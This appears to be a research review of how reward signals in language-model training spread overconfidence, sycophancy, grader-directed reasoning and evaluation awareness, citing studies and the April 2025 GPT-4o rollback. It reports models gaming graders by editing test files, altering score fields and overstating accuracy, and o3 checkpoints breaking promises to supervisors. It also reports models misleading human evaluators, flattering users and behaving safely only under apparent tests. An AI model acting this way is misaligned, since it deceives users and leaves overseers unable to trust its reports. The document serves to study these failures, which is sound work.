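A correctness filter discards a wrong answer whether it says "certainly" or "perhaps", so misplaced certainty carries no extra penalty. Every "certainly" left in the training data then belongs to a right answer. The filter also discards "I don't know", but it keeps a guess that happens to be right. Guessing is therefore a helpful trait, and Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a plain correctness reward encourages overconfident guessing for this reason.

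GRPO penalises confident wrong answers, but it penalises hesitant wrong answers just as much. Suppose two of eight answers to a question are right, and both of those and three of the six wrong ones sound confident. Each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The confident answers' scores add up to +1.73 and the hesitant ones' to −1.73, so training still favours the confident tone. Filtering and GRPO favour a hesitant tone only if confident answers pass less often than hesitant ones, as they might on questions that invite a common misconception. Neither method corrects misplaced certainty on questions the model always gets wrong, where it may be worst, because the filter keeps none of the answers and GRPO scores them all zero.

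A more confident tone doesn't by itself make a model overconfident, because accuracy rises too. Let p be the pass rate on some set of questions, and let c₁ and c₀ be the average confidence of right and wrong answers. If the model learns to reproduce the kept answers exactly, then

rise in accuracy = 1 − p,

rise in average confidence = (1 − p)(c₁ − c₀).

Because confidence lies between 0 and 1, perfect training on the kept answers can't raise confidence on the same questions by more than it raises accuracy. For example, a model that is right half the time, 90% confident when right and 70% confident when wrong has an average confidence of 80%, which is 30 points above its accuracy. Perfect training would raise its accuracy on these questions to 100% and its confidence to 90%, leaving it slightly underconfident. But if the tone carries over to new questions and the skill doesn't, the model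 will be 90% confident on them and still right half the time, so its overconfidence will have grown from 30 points to 40.

### Confidence after training on correctness alone

This pattern appears in results from Damani and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They often removed some of the relevant paragraphs. They rewarded one model only for correct answers, and another for both correct answers and accurately stated confidence.

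| Model | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the correctness reward, calibration improved on the training task, where accuracy rose by 23 points, and got worse on the other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed. The trained model's calibration error equaled its share of wrong answers, 37% on the training task and 46% on the other datasets, and its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Both results would follow if the model claimed about 100% confidence every time. The same reasoning puts the untrained model's stated confidence at about 93%.

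The reward can't have selected those numbers directly, because this model stated its confidence only when asked in the tests, never during training. Training may have selected a more assured style of reasoning, which led to higher numbers, or the numbers may have drifted for unrelated reasons. Measuring how hedging in the untrained model's reasoning correlates with correctness, and repeating the run with random rewards, would help decide between these explanations.

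Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO, and its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Some of that rise was warranted, since accuracy across five benchmarks rose from 49.0% to 60.4%. The calibration error of the model's token probabilities fell from 0.311 to 0.248.

Ma and colleagues nevertheless report that overconfidence worsened. Their measure, a version of the error that counts only groups where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. By their formula, this measure can't be larger than the full error, so they probably averaged over the overconfident groups alone. If so, overconfidence became more severe where it occurred, but not necessarily more common.

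After training, the model's stated confidence was much less useful, and a user could hardly rely on it to decide which answers to check. The probability that a right answer came with a higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.609 to 0.532. Random numbers would give 0.5. Calibration error still fell, from 0.435 to 0.372, partly because accuracy rose.

Ma and colleagues also argue that overconfidence is a structural consequence of rewarding correctness. One of their propositions is that any model with the highest possible expected accuracy puts all its probability on a single correct output. That is wrong when a question has several correct outputs, because a model that spreads its probability over them is just as accurate. They also show that if confidence and correctness have a positive covariance, raising accuracy raises an overconfident model's confidence. This is the selection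 term again. In the proof, they hold accuracy fixed when they calculate the effect on calibration, although the same step raises accuracy by at least as much as confidence.

That reply works if we measure confidence by wording or stated numbers, but not if we measure it by token probabilities. Making an answer more probable then raises its confidence score by definition, so the same text scores higher after training and the transmission term is no longer zero.

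Confidence can also rise over repeated rounds without a matching gain in accuracy. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) describes a model that started out calibrated but became overconfident by 4.9 percentage points over five rounds of self-training, while its accuracy went from 57.3% to 56.7%. The drift was consistent across three seeds, and better skill can't explain it. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), Huang found that calibration error rose steadily over rounds of self-improvement. Correcting the model's confidence in every round worked better than correcting it once, before or after self-improvement.

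### Rewards that score confidence

Damani and colleagues' second model stated a confidence q with each answer and earned

reward = r − (q − r)²,

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81, and the same answer given with 10% confidence earns −0.01. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, and is then p². The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its chances honestly.

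Some penalties for poor calibration lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty, a model with an even chance of being right can expect to earn at most 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, but it can earn 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) sets out general conditions under which a reward encourages both accuracy and calibration, so that a model can't gain by deliberately answering wrong.

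The calibration reward cut calibration error on HotpotQA to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by about one point. On other datasets the error was still 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. Prompting the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty only lowered its error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34.

In Ma and colleagues' tests, the same reward seemed to reduce accuracy more. The model trained with it scored 32.8% on AIME 2024, while the model trained with ordinary GRPO scored 40.0% when it also had to state its confidence. Across five benchmarks, though, the gap was less than one percentage point (56.5% against 57.4%).

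Their own method scores the two parts of an output separately. It rewards the reasoning and answer only for correctness, and the confidence statement only for matching a blend of that answer's correctness and the pass rate of all answers sampled for the question. The resulting model reached 60.8% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.128. Scoring them separately also blocks a route for hitchhiking, because a confident statement no longer gets credit just for following a right answer.

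### Judges that favour confident answers

Preference training usually has no answer key, so the effect on confidence depends on the judge. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached random confidence scores to copies of finished answers, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10). Reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, even when the dataset marked the answer as worse. In this form of the rescoring test, the copies differed only in stated confidence, so the judge was rewarding confidence itself.

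Leng and colleagues' training runs show when that fault matters. They write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but in their results table it lowered Llama 3 8B's calibration error in 9 of 12 comparisons with the starting model. When a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence score, which the reward model could then see, the error was higher than under ordinary PPO in 9 of the 12 comparisons. The results for Mistral 7B were mixed.

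They then retrained the judge to prefer high confidence on the better of two answers and low confidence on the worse. With this judge, Llama 3 8B's calibration error on GSM8K was 6.4 points lower than with ordinary PPO, and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher.

A model can also become more convincing without stating a number. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks and had people judge outputs for 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had written them. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per question. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

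| Task | Reward in training | Rise in human approval, points | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Model of general chat preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading | Model of human judgements on this task | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest unit tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The trained reading model invented or selected evidence more persuasively and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model produced wrong programs that were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

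To test whether a persuasive style had spread because it accompanied correct answers, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with actual correctness as the reward. Correctness improved, and approval of wrong outputs rose much less than in the original training. In the reading task, the arguments were often unconvincing, and evaluators tended to choose "unsure". The persuasiveness therefore came mainly from the faulty rewards.

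The programming reward did not measure readability, so the harder-to-read code is a better candidate for hitchhiking. It may have helped the model pass weak tests, or it may have accompanied something else that did. Rescoring clearer versions of the programs can't distinguish these explanations, because versions that do the same thing would get the same test results. A training run that prevented the model from writing tangled code could distinguish them by showing whether it still learned to pass the two tests.

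### Agreement in preference data

In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues examined whether people comparing answers prefer those that agree with the user. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports their findings that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, and that optimizing for the resulting reward models sometimes sacrificed truthfulness. Shapira and colleagues add that the preference remained after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. To the extent that raters like agreement, sycophancy is part of what the reward measures, so its growth is not strictly hitchhiking.

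Raters may also favor sycophantic answers by honest mistake, because a rater who shares the user's misconception will think the answer that agrees with it is true. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, and that using separate raters would produce a less sycophantic model.

Their theory also explains why whether sycophancy rises or falls can depend on how strongly training optimizes for reward. In the ideal case, training multiplies an answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(t × reward), where t is the strength of optimization. Sycophancy on a prompt rises if this factor is larger on average for agreeing answers than for correcting ones.

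Suppose every correcting answer earns a reward of 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers earn 0 and the tenth earns 5. Agreeing answers then earn 0.5 on average. At t = 0.1, the average factors are 1.06 for agreeing answers and 1.11 for correcting ones, so sycophancy falls. At t = 1, they are 15.7 and 2.7, so sycophancy rises, because the few agreeing answers that earn 5 now dominate the average. A short pilot run could therefore show sycophancy falling when a longer run would increase it.

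To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they had a model write 64 responses agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of n samples made the model more sycophantic on those prompts but less sycophantic on the others, which were the majority.

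The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of agreement, because the two sets of responses may also differ in detail, fluency or tone. A cleaner test would keep the answer fixed and change only the user's suggestion. For example, if the judge scores "Sydney" higher as the capital of Australia when the user suggested Sydney than when the user suggested Melbourne, it is rewarding agreement. If the score stays the same, the advantage of agreeing answers must come from something else.

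### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, on 25 April 2025. The company began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with fresher data and changes to the use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

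A small change in the mix of reward signals can reverse whether training removes or spreads flattery, even when most of the reward stays the same. This is because a trait's covariance with the total reward is the weighted sum of its covariances with each signal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that flattery has a covariance of −0.02 with the main reward and +0.05 with user ratings. With weights of 80% and 20%, the total is −0.006 and training slowly removes flattery. With weights of 70% and 30%, the total is +0.001 and flattery starts to spread.

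Thumbs ratings also come from the people who wrote the prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect rewards to be most sycophantic in that case. OpenAI itself says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In an early statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

Both descriptions suggest that the judge rewarded flattery itself, though they don't prove it. Users may instead have rewarded warm, useful answers that happened to flatter. OpenAI could test this by deleting the flattery from rated answers and rescoring them with a model trained on the thumbs data. Retraining without the thumbs reward would show how much it contributed to the flattery, compared with memory and the other changes.

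The tests before release missed the problem partly because nobody had made low sycophancy a condition of release. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. An A/B test based on ratings couldn't provide an independent check, since it measured the same kind of approval that training had just started to reward.

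OpenAI first edited the system prompt to limit the damage, then spent about a day restoring the previous version of the model. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to treat personality and other behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and to give more weight to testers' impressions when the metrics look good.

### Sycophancy at each stage of training

Preference training may not be where most sycophancy starts. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. Three tests measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, its agreement with users' opinions, and its use of validation and other social flattery in advice. The table gives the scores in per cent.

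| Test | Model | Pretrained | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning right answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agreeing with opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
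| Social flattery | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it in four. Instruction tuning had much larger effects. It increased social flattery and agreement with opinions in all three models but made them less likely to abandon right answers, a difference that a single "sycophancy score" would have hidden.

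The largest rise in agreement with users' opinions after instruction tuning came in OLMo 3's final stage, which used verifiable rewards. Agreement rose from 81.8% to 93.5%. An answer check does not score opinions, so this may be hitchhiking in a real training run. In Tülu 3, the same kind of stage added only 1.5 points. To establish hitchhiking, researchers would have to confirm that no judge of style contributed to the reward, then repeat the stage with several seeds and with random rewards. They could also check whether agreeable answers passed more often on the training tasks, as answers with copied hints did in Soubki and colleagues' experiment.

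Other measurements point to a different origin for sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Pretrained models already leaned towards an answer suggested in the prompt, more so when it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But they largely kept their answers when a user simply objected, while every later version changed its answers more often than the pretrained model it came from.

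That seems to contradict Yang and colleagues' finding that pretrained models abandoned right answers most often, but the two studies used different tests. Yang and colleagues used increasingly forceful objections, up to invented support for the wrong answer, and had a language model judge the free-form replies. Yao and colleagues used a bare objection and tracked which option the model chose.

Yao and colleagues also separate how far a suggestion moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer. They measure firmness as log(probability of the model's own answer / probability of the suggested answer), and the push as how much the suggestion reduces it. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the initial firmness. A model that gives its own answer 60% and the suggested one 20% has a firmness of 1.1, so a push of 2 changes its answer. At 95%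 and 2%, the firmness is 3.9, so the same push is too small to change the answer.

Training that makes a model more confident can therefore make it look less sycophantic even if users' suggestions influence it as much as before. This could explain some of the apparent reductions in sycophancy, and measuring that influence at each stage would show how many.

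## Reasoning about graders and tests in real training runs

Before writing a function, a model may note that the tests probably include an empty list. It is then reasoning about its grader, the program or model that scores its output. The note does no harm and may prevent a bug. But a model that handles the empty list only because it expects a test may not handle it when it expects none.

Reasoning about the grader is visible in the text, while reward-seeking is a disposition that a model can have without writing about graders. Both differ from reward hacking, and *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives examples of the difference. A boat-racing program that learned to spin in circles for points was hacking its reward, but it had no concept of a grader. A language model that considers hardcoding the answers to unit tests, but decides not to because a grader would probably catch it,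 is seeking reward without hacking.

### How the habit could spread under a faultless grader

Reasoning about the grader can raise a model's pass rate even when the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, because guessing what the tests cover leads the model to look at the requirements again. This reasoning also applies to every training task, so Apollo Research expects varied training to favour it.

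However, a model that reasons about what the user needs checks the same requirements and passes just as often. Suppose answers pass 50% of the time without such a check and 60% of the time with one, whatever prompted it. If the filter is the same as in the earlier examples and the pass rates stay constant, the shares change as follows.

| Rounds completed | No check | Check for the user's sake | Check for the grader's sake |
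|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 39.2% | 45.6% | 15.2% |
| 20 | 9.4% | 67.9% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 0.3% | 74.8% | 24.9% |

Reasoning about the grader becomes five times as common because it does better than no check, even though it does only as well as reasoning about the user. Checks made with the user in mind remain three times as common as those made with the grader in mind throughout. Under Geodesic's learning rule, which more strongly reinforces the more common of two equally rewarded behaviours, that ratio would increase.

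A small flaw in the grader changes this. If thinking about the grader lets the model exploit a faulty test on 3 tasks in 100 that it would otherwise fail, answers that involve such thinking pass 63% of the time instead of 60%. Their odds relative to the user-minded answers then grow by 5% per round, and the two kinds become equally common after 23 rounds.

### Two copies of a model with opposite beliefs

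When the grader and the user want the same thing, a model that serves one behaves like a model that serves the other. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. The method has three steps:

1. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, set in a world where the grader and another party disagree. For example, the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users prefer ordinary loops.
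2. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Both copies do the same coding tasks. The gap is the rate of list comprehensions in the first copy minus the rate in the second.

The gap is positive when the model follows the grader over the users, negative when it follows the users over the grader, and zero when it ignores both. The documents describe only what each party prefers and never show a model acting on those preferences, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate.

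Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but models often suspect a test. One reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Describing only one party's preference leaves it unclear whom the model is trying to please. In an early version of the experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required list comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law, and started using them. Giving two parties conflicting preferences removes that ambiguity.

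To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. The researchers think the training had instilled the preference for users only weakly, and the original model already leaned towards the grader. The method can therefore miss a deliberately trained preference.

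### Four checkpoints of o3

Højmark and colleagues then measured four checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. They used three choices of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. To cover these, they fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

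On average, the grader's advantage over each of the other three parties grew between the early and late checkpoints. The gaps among those three changed much less. The grader's advantage grew clearly on the short Python tasks but unevenly elsewhere. On coding tasks with an ethical dilemma, its advantage over users more likely shrank than grew.

Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model needs a tool to finish its task, but it can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One copy learned from its documents that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned these two preferences swapped. The table shows how often each copy made the promise and broke it.

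| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before this fine-tuning, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at about the 87% rate shown in the table. Teaching it that the grader rewards finishing the task changed little, while teaching it that the grader rewards honesty almost stopped the promise-breaking. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents pushed the rate well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made it more salient, regardless of who preferred it. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, also showed a small gap early in training and a large one late.

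In one output, the late copy recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that unit tests would grade the task, made the promise and broke it. In another test, with no planted beliefs, a user asked for an odd number, but a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4.

None of this evidence comes from the o3 that OpenAI released, which had further training. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who had studied the model's reasoning said it was an open question how much later training removes the tendency rather than just masking it. But the researcher thought the tendency was "definitely not completely undone".

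The same method gave larger gaps for two models after Redwood Research trained them with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where both learned to edit the test files. For list comprehensions on short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points before that training to 86 after it for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Training a version on the same tasks with tests it couldn't edit would show whether learning to edit the tests widened the gap or reinforcement learning on code would have done so anyway.

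### What could have caused the rise

The gap may grow at o3's later checkpoints partly because the model remembers the documents more often, which gives it more chances to act on them, whatever its motives. On ten of the task sets, the researchers looked at the 20% of outputs with the longest reasoning. The late checkpoint mentioned the planted preferences in about 11% of these outputs, compared with about 1% for the early checkpoint.

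When Højmark and colleagues kept only outputs that recalled the preferences correctly, the average gap still grew. That is reassuring, but the restriction left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's outputs on each of those ten task sets, and the few outputs in which the early model mentions its grader are unlikely to be typical of it.

The researchers estimated a probability close to 100% that the average gap grew, but that figure accounts only for chance differences between outputs. They fine-tuned one copy of the model for each combination of beliefs and used the same copies for all 14 task sets, so a quirk in one copy could affect every set. When they repeated the training for one combination five times on a smaller model, the rates stayed within 4 to 6 points of each other, which is small compared with a gap of 78 points. However, the five training sets shared more than 80% of their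 documents, so this result understates the variation.

I would be more cautious about the cause than about the rise itself.

The evidence comes from a single training run, which nobody repeated with random rewards or different graders, so the study can't distinguish between several explanations. Some of o3's graders may have rewarded exploits, which would make the reward faulty. Reasoning about the grader may have helped on honest tasks, or it may have accompanied something else that helped, such as longer and more careful work. Chance could also have played a part.

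No one can correlate the gap with reward one output at a time either, because the gap is a property of a whole model. The nearest substitute is written reasoning about the grader. On tests designed to provoke such reasoning, the two o3 checkpoints wrote it in 30 to 32% of outputs and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%, so some of those actions came without any mention of a grader. OpenAI could take outputs from an early checkpoint, compare the pass rates of those with and without such reasoning on each training prompt, and see whether the difference predicts the later rise.

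Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 describes internal signs that the model distinguishes easily exploited environments from others. These signs grew over training, as did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. In the nearest thing to a suppression test, Anthropic pushed the model's internal activity away from its representation of the grader. The model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

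That suggests the trait helped the model earn reward, at least in those environments, rather than just spreading alongside traits that did. But the lost reward may have come from exploits rather than honest work. The drop could also be a side effect of the intervention, since interfering with a model's internal activity can make it worse at everything. Pushing that activity equally hard in an unrelated direction would test for this.

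Counting written mentions also misses some cases. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

People also disagree about what a model like o3 wants. Some who saw its reasoning at the end of the capabilities run concluded that it wanted only reward on the current task. In the discussion under *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, one participant argued that o3 wants to solve the task, and only in certain kinds of coding work. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds other possible motives, such as wanting to be deployed. Any of these motives could lead a model to satisfy its grader during training. If they earn the same reward, selection doesn't favour one over another, and a gap between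 the grader and three other parties doesn't show which one the model has.

### The attempt with Olmo 3

In December 2026, vigji tried to replicate the o3 result during a training course by comparing versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning with checkable answers, but did not find the effect.

One possible reason is the amount and variety of training. OpenAI hasn't published the details of o3's run, but it was probably much larger than Olmo's. The order of training differs too. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* describes fine-tuning on outputs from leading models, then preference training, then reinforcement learning. By then the model has already copied many working habits from those leading models, which leaves less for reinforcement learning to change. Olmo's developers also released versions that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which would better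 test whether the reward alone produces the effect.

Model size may matter because a smaller model may have only a vague idea of what a grader is. Small models can still learn to hack, though. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model that did so when its environment rewarded hacking. Hacking requires less understanding of graders than reward-seeking does, as the spinning boat shows.

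The method itself could also be responsible. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results, and they warn that finding nothing in a new model may only reflect a poor set-up. For example, Kimi K2.5 had learned to edit test files, yet its gap was only 15 points, perhaps because the documents were about OpenAI's graders and leadership and Kimi comes from another company. Applying the method to an Olmo model known to hack would show whether it can detect reward-seeking in that family.

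Until someone does that, the Olmo result is good evidence against the idea that any reinforcement learning with a correctness check will produce a large, easily measured tendency to side with the grader, but weak evidence about whether o3's training produced one.

### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It resembles reasoning about a grader, but a model can notice a test without changing its behavior. Researchers usually measure it by having another model search the first model's reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test".

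Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) tracked such remarks through the training of Olmo 3 in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, using five safety benchmarks and the same judge model for every stage. The remarks were almost absent in pretraining, at about 1%. They became much more common with supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply with preference training, and rose again with reinforcement learning.

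The first rise may be imitation, since the fine-tuning data came from other models that may already have had the habit. The last rise is a better candidate for hitchhiking. Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3.1 Think, both with 32 billion parameters, share the same pretraining, fine-tuning, preference and reinforcement learning data. The only difference is that Olmo 3.1 Think had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, and it mentions being tested roughly twice as often, even though a check on the final answer doesn't reward such remarks.

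Longer reasoning could by itself explain a rise in the share of outputs that remark on a test. If a model makes such a remark about once in every 50,000 tokens of reasoning, then doubling its reasoning from 5,000 to 10,000 tokens raises the share from about 10% to 18%, even if the rate per token stays the same. Reporting remarks per thousand tokens would separate the effect of length from a change in the rate. If the rate also doubled, the next step would be to check whether outputs with such remarks pass more often on the training problems.

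Awareness of tests and reward-seeking need separate measurements because, in the Olmo model family, remarks about tests increased with reinforcement learning, but vigji found no growing preference for the grader.

The pattern also appears outside Olmo. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which models remarked on being tested far more often after capabilities training, before any training against scheming (covertly pursuing goals the developers don't share). It also reviews mixed evidence on whether awareness changes behaviour. In one set of experiments, reasoning about being evaluated made models take fewer covert actions, so some of the apparent benefit of training against scheming may have come from models recognising the test.

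Models can also change their behaviour without mentioning a test. The review cites a 2026 experiment in which fine-tuning on documents about how evaluations work made models score as safer, though they never mentioned being tested. In *Training Natural Schemers*, the model with a planted disposition to act differently under oversight mentioned being tested in 0 to 1% of episodes, both before and after reinforcement learning. The original model and the control did so in 6 to 23%. Someone who relied on these remarks would have judged the model with the planted disposition the least aware of the three.

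A developer could filter out every training output that mentions a test, but the remaining outputs would still include those in which the model noticed the test without mentioning it.

### Environments that reward the exploit

Some environments directly reward the unwanted behaviour. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, describes four small "vulnerability games", each with a deliberate loophole that the researchers never told the model to use.

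- In one game, compliance depended on context, and models learned to appear safe only in situations that looked like tests.
- In another, an automatic metric stood in for quality, and models learned to copy text that raised it.
- A third left the score field exposed, and models learned to change it.
- In the last, models assessed their own answers and learned to overstate how often they were right.

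These are cases of faulty rewards, not hitchhiking, as the rescoring test would show. The o3 run is harder to classify because nobody outside OpenAI knows which of its graders had loopholes.

The games are still relevant to hitchhiking. Ordinary measures of task performance sometimes stayed level or even improved while the exploit spread, as can happen with a passenger trait. The first game also shows that an environment can reward a model for recognising tests. When remarks about tests become more common in a real run, developers should check whether any environment does this before concluding that the remarks merely accompany correct answers.

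Some of the exploits carried over to other situations, but only in limited ways. They also passed from a capable teacher to student models fine-tuned on its outputs, so an exploit in a finished model may come from a teacher's training. If it does, checking the model's own rewards would not reveal the source. In several cases, the exploits were harder to remove from models that had learned them through reinforcement learning than from the students.
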